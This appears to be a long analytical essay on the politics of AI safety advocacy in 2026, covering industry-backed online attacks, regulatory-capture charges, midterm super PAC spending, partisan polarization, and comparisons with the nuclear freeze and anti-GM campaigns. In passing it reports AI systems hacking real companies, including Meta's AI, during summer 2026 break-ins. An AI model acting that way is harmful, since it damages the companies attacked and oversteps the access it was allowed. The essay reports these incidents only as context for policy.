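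Much of the traffic came from a few overlapping groups. Johnston names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with ties to the AI industry, and Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation without disclosing its donors. Johnston also names the White House, the *All-In* podcast and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

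Johnston includes some facts that weaken his own case. Several of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype. Johnston also could not establish how some other commentators were connected to the industry.

His data show that many people with a stake in AI made the same arguments at the same time, but not whether someone organised this or whether people who already agreed reacted to the same news. Private messages or payments would be much better evidence of coordination. He also counted only the critics' posts, so his data don't allow a comparison with the advocates' own campaign.

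That comparison matters because the critics' main argument is about money. They say safety groups run a paid influence campaign, and Johnston concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public. The critics are right to want the public to know this, and to ask whether paid promotion helped Coxon's thread spread. But the industry's political groups are also rich, and funding does not make a warning false. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would be just as worrying if nobody had funded the people who talk about it.

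On 25 September Johnston thought the backlash was working in many ways, and cited the White House as an example. The administration's later decisions make that doubtful. By 9 October it had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and in early December the force gave leading AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. According to Amodei, a White House accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. President Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax, which suggested a serious backfire, but his government kept tightening oversight of AI companies. The April disclosure about Claude Mythos had prompted that policy, and the online attacks do not seem to have stopped it.

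### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November outline got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means a regulated industry gaining control of its own rules, often to keep competitors out.

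The leaked October draft gives the charge some support, since a company that writes a weak law for itself is doing roughly what Sacks describes. The November outline fits the charge less well. It would let the government block risky training, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Those rules would bind whichever company was ahead, since a small competitor would rarely have a model powerful enough to trigger them.

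Critics who want more regulation share Sacks's suspicion of Amodei. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". They want the government to set the standards, as it would under the SAFE AI Act. If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, that is a reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the rules, but the country could still need them.

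### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, it accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

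The campaign targeted Anthropic, whose executives had publicly called for slower AI development, which put it among the companies closest to the organisers' own position. There is a reasonable argument for that choice. Amodei writes in his November essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the same way, if researchers began to refuse Anthropic's offers because it had dropped its promise to pause, it would have a strong reason to restore the promise.

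The campaign could also lead executives at other companies to conclude that it is safer to make no safety promises, since a company that abandons its promises now faces a public campaign and one that never made any may not. The statement also gives people who oppose any regulation a respectable source to quote against the most prominent executive asking for regulation.

The signatures are a poor guide to support for a slowdown because some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can agree with safety researchers that Anthropic is hypocritical while wanting the opposite remedy. Better evidence that the campaign helps would be Anthropic restoring its promise to pause, candidates giving the statement as their reason for declining a job, or rival companies making new commitments. If rivals start withdrawing commitments and cite how Anthropic was treated, that would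 be evidence that the campaign backfired.

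## Party polarization and the 2026 US elections

Many of the people who attacked AI safety groups in September 2026 were close to the White House, and President Trump joined in. If Republican voters take their view of AI from him, a campaign could raise average support for regulation and still make a law harder to pass. Suppose the two parties are the same size, 60% of each favours a bill, and a campaign raises support to 85% among Democrats but lowers it to 45% among Republicans. Average support rises to 65%, but most Republican voters oppose the bill, and their senators probably will too.

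### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people have time to study AI policy, and many instead rely on elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or other trusted figure about which side to take. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that liberal students backed a harsh welfare plan when told that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one when told that Republicans did. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found that Republicans became more likely to support a policy when told that Trump supported it, whether the policy was conservative or liberal.

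Cues last longer when a position becomes part of people's identity, because changing their minds then means disagreeing with their friends. People can also come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, which psychologists call moralization. A researcher discussing AI in Speak and Regret, a newsletter on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's site, describes people who said they would keep opposing an AI application however much good it did. New evidence will not persuade people who hold a view this firmly, whether they support or oppose AI.

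Opponents' money can speed this up. An industry can pay for advertisements that tie a policy to an unpopular politician, or threaten to fund a challenger in a legislator's next primary. Members from safe seats worry much more about that threat than about the general election.

### What happened to climate change

The partisan split over climate change is what AI safety advocates most want to avoid repeating. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only four in ten Republicans. By 2021, roughly eight in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans did.

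Researchers disagree about who caused the split. One early clue comes from autumn 1997, when the Clinton White House campaigned for an international climate treaty. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. They reported in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (2000) that overall opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it.

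Many writers blame Republican leaders and the fossil fuel industry for the partisan divide over climate change. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty, and the industry funded much of the effort to spread doubt. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, found that signals from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern from 2002 to 2010, while scientific information had very little.

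In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared the timing of politicians' statements in the news with shifts in the polls. They concluded that Republicans grew more sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. The public face of the climate campaign was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president and presidential candidate. Republican leaders' opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the parties was already wide in 2008, when the Republican nominee, John McCain, was campaigning for a limit on emissions.

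This suggests that a cause can lose one party's voters because the other party's leaders embrace it. It doesn't show that climate campaigners themselves caused the split, since Merkley and Stecula's evidence concerns politicians.

### Republicans and Democrats on AI

Politicians are already divided by party over AI regulation. In *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, the consultancy Penta scored 2026 candidates from −100 (most regulation) to +100 (least). Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, with little overlap. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025), thought Republicans were following the Trump administration in its skepticism of any AI industry regulation.

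Voters are much less divided. The best comparison over time comes from a Pew Research Center question about whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 2021 | More concerned than excited about AI | 31% | 45% |
| Pew | 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
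| Gallup | 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

In 2021 Republicans were the more worried party by 14 points. By 2025 Democrats had caught up, and in the 2026 poll that Labow reports, they were 22 points more worried than Republicans about the pace of development. The polls asked different questions, so they can't be used to measure how much the gap grew in a year, but the direction is fairly clear. Unlike on climate, the change between 2021 and 2025 came from Democrats becoming much more worried, while Republicans did not become less worried.

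Campaigners may have had little to do with the partisan shift in concern about AI. A Democrat was president in 2021 and a Republican in 2025, and people tend to worry more about a technology when they distrust the government overseeing it. Trump's closeness to technology executives gave Democrats another reason for suspicion.

Democrats and Republicans still agree on a lot about AI. Similar shares of each told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, whereas most voters would readily choose a party on climate change.

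Republicans seem divided over slowing AI down, despite Trump's opposition. He argues that a slowdown would help China, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and he called the danger of AI a hoax in the same month as the poll, yet 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* points out that his December 2025 order against state AI laws had also challenged voters in Republican states such as South Dakota, as well as in California. Republican support for a slowdown might have been higher without his opposition, but a single poll can't show that.

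Experiments could test whether a sponsor's party changes Republicans' support for an AI bill. Researchers could describe the same bill to four groups of Republicans, naming a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor, sponsors from both parties or no sponsor. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 1,560 Republicans in each group to detect a five-point difference in support, or more than 6,000 in all. Most national polls include only a few hundred Republicans.

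### What the campaign groups spent

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the groups that spent substantial amounts into three. The first is Leading the Future, a fund that technology investors launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The fund supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws.

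The second is Public First, which wants binding safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic through an affiliated nonprofit. Its leaders think both parties have to take up the issue, so one of its funds backs Democrats and another backs Republicans.

Gage calls the third group AI populists. They include Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, and Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions and people who work in AI. They are less concerned with extinction than with who controls the technology, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

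By 6 November the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million and the industry's groups $27.9 million, even though opponents of regulation still had the richer donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the AI groups' combined share was about 2%.

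News stories often gave a much larger figure, $250 million. That total comes from White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and the cryptocurrency industry spent $170.5 million of it. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the two industries' groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. That finding is therefore mostly about cryptocurrency.

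### Which candidates won

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and flipped more than 40 House seats. The table gives the AI groups' general election results for the candidates Gage names, leaving out safe seats where Leading the Future backed the favorite. Alliance for a Better Future is a separate conservative group that shares the industry's views.

| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed | Candidates it opposed |
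|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost | |
| Alliance for a Better Future | | 3 lost | |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost | |
| Tomorrow Together | | | 6 Republicans, all lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | | | 4 Republicans and 1 Democrat, all lost |

The populists' record of eleven wins out of eleven counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes it hard to tell what effect their money had, and the rest of the table supports this warning. It covers 24 different candidates, 18 Republicans and six Democrats. One Republican and five Democrats won, so predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 22 of the 24.

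For example, in one Florida race, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as Democrats did nearly everywhere.

The industry's largest spending in a close race, $4.8 million according to press reports, went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt her, but South Carolina was one of several conservative states that Democrats won that night.

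The effect of AI money is easier to see in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a law the industry disliked. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had also campaigned on AI safety. The other well-known author of a state AI law, California's Scott Wiener, won a seat in the House with Public First's support.

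The $8 million of hostile advertising that Bores drew by sponsoring a strict AI law may still deter legislators elsewhere, and the election results would not show that. But the industry's groups don't seem to think their spending succeeded. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the groups changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future ended with just over $20 million unspent and says it is looking to 2028.

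The counter-mobilization that safety laws helped provoke therefore cost advocates a lot of money in 2026 but caused them few visible defeats. It might do more damage in a year when Republicans are winning, since three of the four candidates it backed in close races were Republicans.

### What voters meant

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said that AI or data centres would matter most to their vote. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 3% thought AI was the country's most important problem. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

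Both results can be accurate. A voter who cares most about prices may also dislike a data centre that she blames for her electricity bill, so she might name the economy as her top issue and still say AI was a major factor when asked about it. The exit poll probably overstates AI's influence, because people readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster brings it up. Asking for a top issue misses voters for whom AI was part of a larger complaint. Hashim and colleagues think AI added to worries about corruption, jobs and bills, all of which favoured Democrats.

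*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans joined in, and a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centres.

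The clearest votes were local, with 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres going against the industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed having a data centre nearby voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby.

Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He teaches AI at the University of Montreal and founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI's risks. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and one in which most respondents, including 70% of Democrats, want American companies to stop voluntarily until Congress acts. He also points to two governors' races. In Texas, Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building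 data centres. In New Hampshire, the Republican Kelly Ayotte made the same demand and won.

The polls are good evidence that people like the idea of a pause, but support for it falls sharply when pollsters offer mandatory safety standards as an alternative. The elections add little evidence of support for a pause. Voters in the 41 localities were deciding whether to allow buildings near their homes, and someone who likes AI might still vote against noise and higher bills. Both governors' races also involved many other issues, and Abbott lost in a year when Democrats were winning in unlikely places.

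The evidence better fits the view that voters were reacting to bills, jobs and the power of rich companies. This view explains why so few named AI itself, why the advertisements concentrated on data centres, and why Republicans who voted for their party also rejected local projects. Some voters surely wanted AI development to stop, but the ballots don't show how many. Exit pollsters could learn more by asking opponents of data centres whether they would accept one that lowered their bills, or one built in another state, since people who wanted to stop AI would say no to both.

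The vote may slow AI anyway. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Advocates who want slower development could count that as progress, whatever the voters meant. But voters worried about their bills, like the October marchers with other grievances, may lose interest once their own problem eases.

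### The votes that a federal law still needs

Hashim concluded that AI did not decide most people's votes but that the result made strong legislation much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), also expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the result as a vote for guardrails and says Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She sponsors one of the main bills, so she has an interest in reading the result that way.

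On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including eleven Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. The disagreement about partisan allies is largely over how to win the support of those Republicans, or of Trump himself.

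Hashim thinks Trump may come round because he hates losing and the party has just lost badly. In one sign of movement on the right, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party should write Trump's AI accord into law so that it can win the issue by 2028. This is only one opinion piece, but it is what one would expect if Republicans thought the Democrats' position was popular. On climate change, many Republicans drew the opposite lesson.

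### Should advocates accept partisan allies?

Some advocates avoid groups that work for one party because they fear Republicans will come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Public First takes a similar approach by funding candidates in both parties. The populists instead back Democrats. Their approach did better in November, but it was bound to in a year that favored Democrats.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that the fear of polarization is mistaken, because a politician who takes up a popular position looks better and the position looks no worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his deployment in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. Joe Biden's handling of the border was also unpopular, and Republican attacks did not make him want a looser border. When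 Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him on the issue.

Lovely concludes that advocates should make AI as salient as they can, with help from anyone who has a large audience. He also wants donors to fund right-wing groups, and doubts that many would refuse money from a donor who also funds the left. Janssen (2026) describes in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* how Sanders and Bannon, a conservative strategist, already agree on a good deal.

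Lovely's examples show that presidents sometimes yield to pressure from the other party. Tariffs are an imperfect comparison, though. Trump paused the largest of them in April 2025 after share and bond prices had fallen, so investors and Democrats were pushing him the same way, whereas on AI they push in opposite directions. According to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, technology shares dropped after the midterms because investors expected fewer data centres. Lovely says it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

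Climate change is a harder case for Lovely. Americans in both parties were worried about it in the 1990s, but it still became polarized once Democratic leaders took it up. He could reply that few people cared strongly about it then, and he limits his claim to issues as prominent and popular as AI has become. The distinction is reasonable, but he wrote less than three months after attention to AI surged, and that attention may not stay so high.

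A position can also keep its public support and still lose in Congress. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans, including most Republicans, supported background checks on all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill to extend the checks, short of the 60 votes it needed, with nearly all Republicans against. The bill's opponents cared more about it than its supporters did, and they voted in primaries. So even if Lovely is right that partisan allies don't reduce public support, the cautious advocates could still be right that such allies make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate.

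The new Congress will provide some evidence either way.

| What to watch | If partisan allies do harm | If a popular position survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republicans who say AI is moving too fast | Falls well below 54% as Democrats promote their bills | Holds steady or rises |
| Support for one bill when researchers vary the sponsor | Republicans like it much less with a Democratic sponsor | The sponsor makes little difference |
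| Republicans in Congress | Co-sponsors withdraw and say the bill has become partisan | More sign on, especially where voters rejected data centres |
| Republican primaries | Challengers attack incumbents for supporting AI rules | Challengers attack incumbents for taking the industry's money |
| Trump | Cites the Democrats' support as a reason to refuse | Signs a similar law and takes the credit |

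The first row needs some care. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, of whom perhaps 800 were Republicans, so a fall of less than about five points between two such polls could easily be chance. A larger fall still wouldn't show whether Republicans were reacting to the Democrats or following Trump. If support fell right after Trump attacked a bill, and hardly moved while Democrats were campaigning for it, his influence would be the better explanation. The experiment with different sponsors avoids this problem, and advocates could run it before the new Congress meets in January.

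Different advocacy groups can take different approaches. A group that lobbies Republican senators has good reason to stay out of Democratic campaigns, while one that organises Democratic voters does not need Republican approval. But opponents may treat them as a single movement with the same donors, as they were already doing in September. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* also raises the possibility that one politician could make AI a party's defining issue, as Trump did with trade in 2016. Advocates would have little control over which party that was.

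## How far the nuclear freeze is a fair comparison for AI

By autumn 2026, both AI safety campaigners and their critics were citing the nuclear freeze. In *Freeze AI!*, an essay for *The Nation*, Lovely (2026) argues that people who want to stop the AI companies should learn from it. Randall Forsberg believed that most of the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. A halt by both superpowers was easier to explain. Lovely also credits the coalition, which brought together radical pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget.

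On 30 November the news site Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development. A day later Rothman (2026) attacked the choice of the nuclear freeze as a model in a National Review post, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He quoted the late columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

Lovely is right that a simple demand helped the freeze to spread, but its simplicity also let people support it without agreeing on what it meant. During the 1982 referendum campaigns, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* argued that voters seldom had enough information to judge the assumptions behind the proposals. "Freeze AI" is even vaguer, since it could mean halting the training of new models, the research behind them or the building of data centres.

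### Krauthammer's objection

According to Partisan Review (1986), Krauthammer thought a freeze would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and remove the leverage America needed to win real cuts. Reason magazine argued in September 1982 that even a freeze that worked would lock in a decade of Soviet gains and stop both sides from replacing large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones.

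The prediction of delay looks wrong, since the campaign probably brought the strategic arms talks forward. Krauthammer himself later weakened the deterrence argument. In *The Obsolescence of Deterrence* (Washington Examiner, 2002), he still called the freeze ridiculous, but attributed the world's escape from nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to luck. His point about leverage holds up better, because Moscow accepted the zero option only after the United States had missiles in Europe to trade. In *Reagan's critics fumbling to save face*, written after Reagan's death, he gave Reagan's hard line all the credit for the resulting treaty, overlooking Gorbachev's role.

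The leverage argument is a good reason to reject an AI pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a pause that China joins. Reason's complaint becomes a selling point, because American critics in 1982 feared that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead, whereas an AI freeze now would preserve an American one. That should make an AI freeze easier to sell in Washington and harder to sell in Beijing. The United States would also still have something to bargain with if it stopped training new models, since China wants the advanced chips that America restricts.

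### Where the two situations differ

Governments built nuclear weapons with public money, so Congress could hurt the MX programme by refusing to fund it. AI companies raise their own money. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide which models to release. Stopping these companies takes a new law, which is harder to get than a vote against funding, so a national freeze on AI is less likely to succeed through Congress.

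Partial successes may be more likely for AI campaigners, though, because they have more ways to apply pressure. A Vermont town meeting could only express an opinion about missiles, but a county can refuse a data centre, a state can fine an AI company, and engineers can resign. The federal government also already has some control over AI releases. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

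Private ownership also lets AI campaigns backfire in a way the freeze didn't, because people who fear the technology can start companies that build it. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who feared AI have only accelerated it. Sam Altman had written about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The charge is stronger against those founders than against people who march or lobby, but a campaign can't control what engineers do once it persuades them of the danger.

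#### Checking that the other side has stopped

Satellites could photograph missile silos, and instruments could detect most underground nuclear tests, although warhead production was harder to monitor. The best hope for enforcing an AI freeze is to control the hardware. *AI is not inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which is conceivable because the supply chain is so concentrated. But unlike warheads, which a government can lock up, published models cannot be recalled. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, quotes a warning from the writer Sebastian Mallaby that smaller laboratories could build hacking systems on models that anyone can download.

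The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that checking compliance is easier than getting governments to commit. The group once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what to do but rival governments would not commit. If the same is true of AI, a treaty is less likely than nuclear arms control was. A freeze could also backfire if it bound only the companies that inspectors can watch, because the others would use the time to catch up.

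#### A danger that people have seen

People in 1982 knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a set of short historical case studies, lists the lack of any such demonstration for AI as an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025) wrote that AI still had not had its "trigger event", a shocking moment that brings new supporters to an existing movement.

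The break-ins of summer 2026 partly filled that gap. That August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition for a temporary pause, opened with the news that Meta's AI had hacked a real company, and said it was the third such case in a few weeks. Incidents like these make success more likely than it was in 2023, but they are far less serious than the bombing of Hiroshima.

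AI campaigners therefore still have to argue from forecasts, and opponents can hold a failed forecast against the whole movement. The freeze campaign largely avoided this kind of backfire. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, adds that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack is misleading and risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Campaigners who also warn about gradual damage would have less to retract if a forecast failed.

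#### Money on the other side

The nuclear freeze's main organised opponent was the White House, whereas AI campaigners face an industry with its own political funds. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes how Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation. Voters also have something to lose, because many use AI at work, while they had no personal use for nuclear missiles. A freeze on new models would let them keep the current ones, but advertisers can make it sound as if they would lose those too.

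Counter-mobilization is more likely than it was in the 1980s, and probably better funded, but it can backfire. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes how Leading the Future's attack helped Alex Bores when he was far from leading his primary. He later lost, but the attack had made him better known.

#### What the rival government makes of the protests

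Soviet leaders treated Western protest as a weapon against Reagan, and the protests probably made them slower to bargain. Chinese leaders could reason the same way. If they expect campaigners to slow American companies anyway, they have little reason to accept limits themselves. They also have a reason to wait that Moscow lacked, because American companies are ahead and a one-sided pause would let Chinese companies catch up. A campaign that demands limits only on American companies is therefore more likely to backfire. The risk is probably small while protests are small, but nobody outside Beijing has records like the Soviet Politburo's minutes to confirm this.

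A two-sided demand reduces the risk, provided that the coalition sticks to it. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports that Humans First has published an "America First AI Policy". Export controls hold a rival back, whereas a joint freeze needs the rival's agreement, so Beijing may doubt the sincerity of a movement that asks for both. The nuclear freeze coalition was just as mixed, but its members wanted the same thing from Moscow.

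There is some helpful contact between American and Chinese scientists. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, says that leading scientists from both countries have already asked for specific limits. This kind of exchange can matter, as it did when Soviet scientists who doubted SDI helped Gorbachev to stop fearing it, but it mattered then because he was willing to listen.

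#### Speed

The Central Park rally came just over two years after Forsberg's call, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came more than five years after the rally. Missile programmes lasted long enough for a campaign this slow to matter. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a movement that needs seven years may win its treaty after the most dangerous decisions have been made. Harrison adds that protest has the most leverage while a technology is young and universities are developing it, which for AI was the 2010s.

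The speed of AI development makes a campaign less likely to succeed fully, but it makes a small success more valuable. A six-month delay would have changed little about the MX missile, whereas Harrison thinks even a short pause in AI might be vital. Speed also makes a backfire harder to undo, because the European protesters had years to wait for a more cooperative rival government and AI campaigners may not.

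### What Harrison's percentages mean

Harrison estimated how much protest mattered in several campaigns against powerful technologies. Each estimate is the probability of the event with the protests minus the probability without them.

| Event | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harvard's planned geoengineering test in Sweden put on hold | 30–60 |
| Specific British emissions policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
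| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" | 20–40 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures measure Y₁ − Y₀ in probabilities, which is the right quantity, but they don't determine how much credit a protest deserves for an event that happened. The middle of the range for Reagan is 30 points, which could mean that his shift had a 10% chance without the protests and 40% with them. In 1,000 imagined reruns of the 1980s with protests, he would shift in 400, and 300 of those shifts would not have happened without the protests, so the protests would have made the difference in 75% of the reruns where he shifted.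 If the chance rose from 60% to 90% instead, they would have made the difference in 300 out of 900, or 33%. Harrison gives only the gap, so a reader can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

This calculation also assumes that protest never prevented the shift. A net gain of 30 points could combine a 35-point gain from reruns where protest caused the shift with a 5-point loss from reruns where protest prevented it, so a positive estimate doesn't rule out some backfire.

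The ranges Harrison calls confidence intervals are judgements based on two to five hours of research per case, not calculations from data. He asks readers to tell him what he has missed, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

The freeze case contains the kind of mistakes that are likely with so little time. Harrison says that Reagan went from suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters to saying "I'm with you", but Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and suggested manipulation that October. Harrison also treats Reagan's remark about arms control getting "hotter and hotter" as a response to public opinion in general, whereas Shultz placed it in an autumn of European demonstrations. It is also unclear what event Harrison scored, because Reagan never moved towards a freeze, though he changed his language and entered talks earlier than planned. If Harrison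 means those changes, 20 to 40 points is believable and perhaps too low for the language. His lower figure for the treaties also fits the archives, which show that much of the pressure behind them came from elsewhere.

Harrison's choice of cases causes a different problem, because he looked for technologies where protest might have been influential. One reason he left out an American supersonic airliner that Congress stopped funding in 1971 is that technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than the protests. His nuclear weapons cases are Kazakhstan, Sweden and the American freeze. He omits the European marches of 1983, which did not stop the missiles from being deployed. This selection is fair for his own question, whether people have ever refused a powerful technology, because a single success would answer it. But his sample cannot show how often such protests work.

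It also makes his practical lessons less reliable. He says that diverse coalitions are more likely to succeed. If 50 of 60 campaigns had broad coalitions, and five of those succeeded along with one of the ten narrow campaigns, the success rate would be 10% for both groups. Yet someone who studied only the six winners would see five broad coalitions and recommend breadth. The estimates are probably too high as well, because choosing cases where protest looks influential at first glance will tend to include some where it had less influence than it seemed to.

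Harrison was more cautious about AI than his table might suggest. In a 2023 reply to a reader, he said that few powerful politicians backed a pause, so protest could more plausibly raise awareness than bring one about. A senator has since proposed a pause.

### The protests against genetically modified crops

Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer match for AI than the nuclear freeze in one respect, because private companies made the product. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new ones. The biotechnology industry was rich, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. Harrison, who has studied this case in much more depth than the other cases, is confident that the protests made a difference.

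The movement against GM food did not need a disaster caused by the crops. Harrison points to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had nothing to do with GM food but made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing. Protesters talked more about injustice than risk, and blamed Monsanto in slogans like "Monsatan". This is encouraging for AI campaigners, who can also blame well-known companies that the public has other reasons to distrust.

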